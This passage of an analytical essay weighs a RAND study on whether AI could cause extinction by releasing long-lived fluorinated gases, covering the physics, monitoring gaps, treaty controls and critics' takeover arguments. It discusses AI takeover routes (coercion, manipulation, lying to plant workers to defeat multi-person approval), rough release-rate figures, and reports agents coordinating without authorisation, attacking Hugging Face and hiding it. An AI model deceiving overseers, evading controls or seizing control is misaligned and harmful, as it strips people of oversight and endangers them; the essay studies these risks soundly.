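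Delay matters much more with a gas that lasts for a thousand years. Only about 13 percent of the CFC-11 released today will remain in the air after a century, compared with about 90 percent of the sulfur hexafluoride. Suppose people needed six years to stop a release of 10 megatons a year, about as long as the rise in CFC-11 went undiscovered. The 60 megatons already in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 1°C, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for 300 megatons. Each further year of release would add about 0.17°C. Engineers can destroy fluorinated gases in concentrated form, but they have no practical way to collect them from the air at a few parts per billion.

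In emphasizing concealment, RAND assumes that people who discovered the release could stop it. Secrecy would matter much less if humans could no longer correct or stop the AI systems running the plants, because detecting the gases at monitoring stations would not help anyone end the release.

### Monitoring and controls in 2025 and 2026

Governments have made uneven progress on monitoring. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. The warning concerned ozone measurements, but the separate networks that sample industrial gases also have long-standing gaps, especially in the global South.

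The parties to the Montreal Protocol discussed those gaps in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, they considered new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the operating arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision. On HFC-23, they encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. They also did not agree on proposals to improve licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade, and will return to them in 2027. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full version of the latest international review, which covers trends in several of these gases, will come out at the end of 2026.

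Controls on production have advanced further, though only for some of the gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the planet but don't destroy ozone. Countries must cut HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85 percent from their baselines, on schedules that end between 2036 and 2047. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), production and consumption both peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

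The amendment doesn't cover sulfur hexafluoride or the perfluorocarbons, which last far longer in the atmosphere than most HFCs. The climate treaties do cover these gases, but they address emissions and don't limit production. Some governments have gone further. In January 2026, for example, the European Union began banning fluorinated gases from much new medium-voltage electrical equipment, with exceptions.

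Vermeer wants governments to restrict "globe-heating chemicals", which he lists alongside cutting nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance as ways to lower the risk of extinction from any cause. He doesn't specify the chemicals or the form the restrictions should take. An obvious way would be to extend the Kigali approach to the longest-lived gases, since a limit on production applies before any gas reaches the air. Although treaties wouldn't bind an AI that had already taken over the factories, they could leave it with less industry to take over, and a smaller legal trade would make unusual production easier to notice early.

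### RAND's verdict

According to The Sociable, the "true extinction threat" that might falsify RAND's hypothesis was malicious geoengineering without AI. RAND wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

RAND's doubt about AI's role is understandable given the size of the task. An AI might be better than people at coordinating thousands of suppliers or at keeping to a plan for decades, but it would still need the mines and plants, and it could not easily hide the gas. RAND concluded more generally that extinction would be implausible unless an actor intended it, and that even such an actor would have to overcome "significant constraints".

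## Objections to the analysis and the evidence since

Most constraints on malicious geoengineering depend on people being able to detect and stop it. In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, replied to RAND that an AI might take away that ability before starting.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It considered RAND's method weak because the team was trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

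Its larger argument was that an AI could first take control and then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. People who seize power by force seldom kill everyone. They show enough strength to make the rest give up. German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The critics put the share of the population killed at about 0.01 percent. They suggested that an AI could also manipulate what people believe, or steal money and hire them. A later post by the same critics, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, describes an AI that kills 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, and frightens the others into submission.

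Rotterdam is a limited precedent because the German army had already invaded and the occupation ended five years later. The critics' argument depends on lasting control, since an AI that people could overthrow after five years would not have unlimited time.

One reader commented that the critics had named no concrete method of killing everyone and had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. A reply argued that control makes the method almost irrelevant, because whoever rules a population can order some of its members to kill the others. That is a method, and past genocides show that it can work on a large scale, but they don't show that it could reach every person on Earth.

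In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a more careful defence of keeping the two questions apart. They distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over their future. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence for one step doesn't establish the steps after it. By this standard, the Observatory has an argument about how an AI might take control but has said little about why it would then kill everyone.

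The complaint about RAND's method weakens its reassurance more than its climate finding. If the AI could cause extinction in ways that RAND never examined, Vermeer has less reason to say that doing so would be "very hard". But one workable way of causing extinction is enough to refute RAND's hypothesis, and finding others wouldn't make the gases any less dangerous.

Vermeer has since answered the claim that nobody can reason about a superintelligence. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, written with Heitzenrater, argues that a superintelligence would still have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. This is a good answer for the climate, because a very intelligent AI might find a better way to extract fluorine but could not change how much heat a given gas absorbs.

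### What loss of control would change

None of these objections affects the physical argument. If 300 megatons of sulfur hexafluoride would warm the Earth by about 5°C and leave the poles habitable, that is true whoever governs the planet. But the feasibility argument changes a great deal if an AI is already in control, because it would not have to hide its factories or finish before people responded.

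The missing deadline matters most for production, because industry could extract the fluorine at a far lower rate. But the gas slowly breaks down, so time doesn't help without limit. For a steady release:

gas in the air = yearly release × lifetime × (1 − e^(−years ÷ lifetime))

If emissions stayed at today's rate of about 10,000 tonnes a year, and sulfur hexafluoride has an atmospheric lifetime of 1,000 years, the amount in the air would level off at about 10 megatons. Reaching 300 megatons after a thousand years would take about 475,000 tonnes a year. That is 47 times present emissions, but it would use only about 8 percent of the fluorspar mined worldwide in 2025. Two or three mines the size of the new one in Xinjiang could supply that much fluorspar.

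With enough time, an AI could also try to make up for the physical shortfall by producing much more than 300 megatons, but materials would then become a problem again. Raising sulfur hexafluoride to one part per million of the atmosphere, the level at which Schwieterman and colleagues expect a substantial effect on a planet's climate, would take about eight times as much fluorine as the world's fluorspar and phosphate reserves combined contain. There is more fluorine in poorer deposits, but mining them would be a far larger undertaking than anything RAND describes.

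By the same argument, the climate route is less important, because an AI that could run the world's mines for centuries without opposition would have quicker ways to kill people. The Observatory doesn't suggest that such an AI would choose global warming.

Loss of control also weakens RAND's argument that the release would have to be intentional. RAND assumed that people would stop a release that wasn't hidden. If they could not, an AI might release the gas simply because it had no reason to care about the effects. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Robots take over most work and then most political power. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that poisons people does not harm machines. Most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side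 effects, although nobody set out to kill them.

Their scenario is a story written to answer the question "But how?", not a forecast with evidence for each step. It also treats the death of "almost all" humans as sufficient, which would not meet RAND's stricter standard. And it gives no reason to make hundreds of megatons of fluorinated gas. Some of these gases, such as HFC-23, are already unwanted by-products, but the industry producing them would have to grow enormously before its waste could heat the planet on this scale.

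RAND's later work gives the critics some support on the separate question of how likely people are to lose control of AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures against an AI that had spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight it. Vermeer judged the existing tools unlikely to be reliable.

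In his work with Heitzenrater, he is more hopeful about stopping an AI before that point. RAND's proposed safeguards include disconnecting important systems from networks, encrypting data, and requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. The critics reply that human attackers have already defeated many such measures, but they take the approval requirement more seriously. If an AI had an even chance of persuading each of five guards, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all five about 3 percent of the time.

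That protection would be weaker in a chemical plant. The AI could tell thousands of workers the same plausible lie about what the gas was for, instead of persuading them to help destroy humanity. Their decisions would then no longer be independent.

### Combining methods

RAND acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several methods. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the researchers wrote that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons struck the surviving population centres.

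The exact tonnage matters less because an AI could combine warming with other methods and because, as RAND concedes, survivors would be more vulnerable to later disasters. A release that left the polar regions habitable might only have to weaken humanity enough for something else to kill the survivors.

Combining methods would be harder than adding up their death tolls suggests, because a nuclear war or pandemic would probably destroy the industry that makes the gases, and the full warming would take decades or centuries to arrive. The AI would also have to overcome the obstacles to each method. RAND's example of a combination pairs pathogens with nuclear weapons, and The Sociable quotes no comparable analysis that includes the gases.

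### The dispute over pausing AI

Vermeer argues that a possible risk of extinction does not justify stopping AI development. In Scientific American, he writes that a shutdown "makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI". He argues that people do care about them and shouldn't give them up to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He would rather fund safety research, which also reduces smaller and more certain harms, and restrict the dangerous tools directly.

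The Observatory considers this far too little. It notes that RAND rated two of the three ways AI might lead to nuclear war as serious risks, and calls a "wait and see" approach to them irresponsible. It objects that RAND discourages a precautionary pause and supports safety research mainly where it would be worth doing anyway.

Vermeer's argument against a shutdown is too quick. Someone can value the benefits of AI highly and still want to stop if the chance of extinction is large enough, and a temporary pause would delay the benefits without giving them up. The conclusion depends on how likely extinction is, which RAND chose not to estimate. The critics don't settle that question either, since they admit that their scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

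"Wait and see" is also not quite fair to Vermeer, because he proposes restrictions. The two sides disagree about where to intervene because they fear different things. A limit on super greenhouse gases would hinder a human attacker, or an AI that still had to work around human institutions. It would do little against an AI that already controlled the factories, so people who expect that outcome want to intervene in AI development itself.

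### Evidence on the four requirements

No research published since the RAND report shows an AI running a chemical industry, or anything close to it. But some research is relevant to whether an AI could meet RAND's four requirements: an aim to cause extinction, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to operate without them.

Lathrop and Vermeer addressed physical control themselves in a 2025 paper with Bonds and other colleagues. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, gained the use of robots. Millions of robots, including drones and self-driving cars, are already at work. If many of them shared a weakness, an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from directing them all. The attacker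 could be a hostile state or an AI acting on its own.

The paper assesses a future threat rather than reporting an experiment, and its examples are mostly of destruction. In one, hijacked machines attack oil and gas storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads and railways. Malicious geoengineering would instead require keeping mines and chemical plants running for decades. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says that autonomous robots do well in predictable conditions but that people still have the advantage in unpredictable ones. Much of the routine work at a chemical plant is predictable, but the robots would also have to deal with unpredictable problems such as burst pipes and flooded mines.

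Researchers have barely studied how close robots are to maintaining an industrial economy by themselves. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* finds good technical work on what robots can do but almost none on what those abilities mean for AI's self-sufficiency. It lists the RAND paper as one of the few exceptions.

Vermeer and colleagues are more precautionary about robots than Vermeer was about AI in general. They want governments to begin building institutions before the technology arrives, because afterwards "it is likely too late". They suggest designing robots for particular tasks, with only the abilities those tasks need. They also raise the possibility of banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the risk. This proposal is the closest to the climate scenario, though it might not cover sulfur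 hexafluoride, because the gas isn't toxic.

The evidence on concealment is more direct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation during a test in July 2026, that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that some had tried to hide what they were doing. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

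This incident is stronger evidence than a hypothetical scenario because it involved real behaviour by AI systems. It shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes and try to deceive their overseers. But the activity METR examined lasted about a week and took place on computers. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so the incident is no evidence of an aim to cause extinction. Hiding actions in computer records is also not much like hiding millions of tonnes of gas from monitoring stations in several countries.

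The incident does make earlier assurances more dated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites RAND's extinction study, judged in February, five months before the attack, that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. Axios also reports that an AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

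People might also lose control without any attack. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how this could happen. The model is about decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A minimal coalition is one that would lose this power if any member left.

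In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems took over two of the seats, only one of the ten would still be entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

They identify three ways for people to lose influence. Organisations can remove humans from decisions, or give AI systems a part in making them. AI can also control the agenda by shaping which options people see. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might not recover: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be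 costly and complicated.

In the climate scenario, agenda control could make detection useless even while humans formally stayed in charge. Officials can't act on a warning about rising gas levels that never reaches them, or vote for a production limit that nobody puts before them. The model doesn't estimate how close any government is to that point, and its end state is a loss of power, not extinction. Still, one of the 2025 report's three authors has now worked on the kind of lasting loss of control that the Observatory accused RAND of leaving out.
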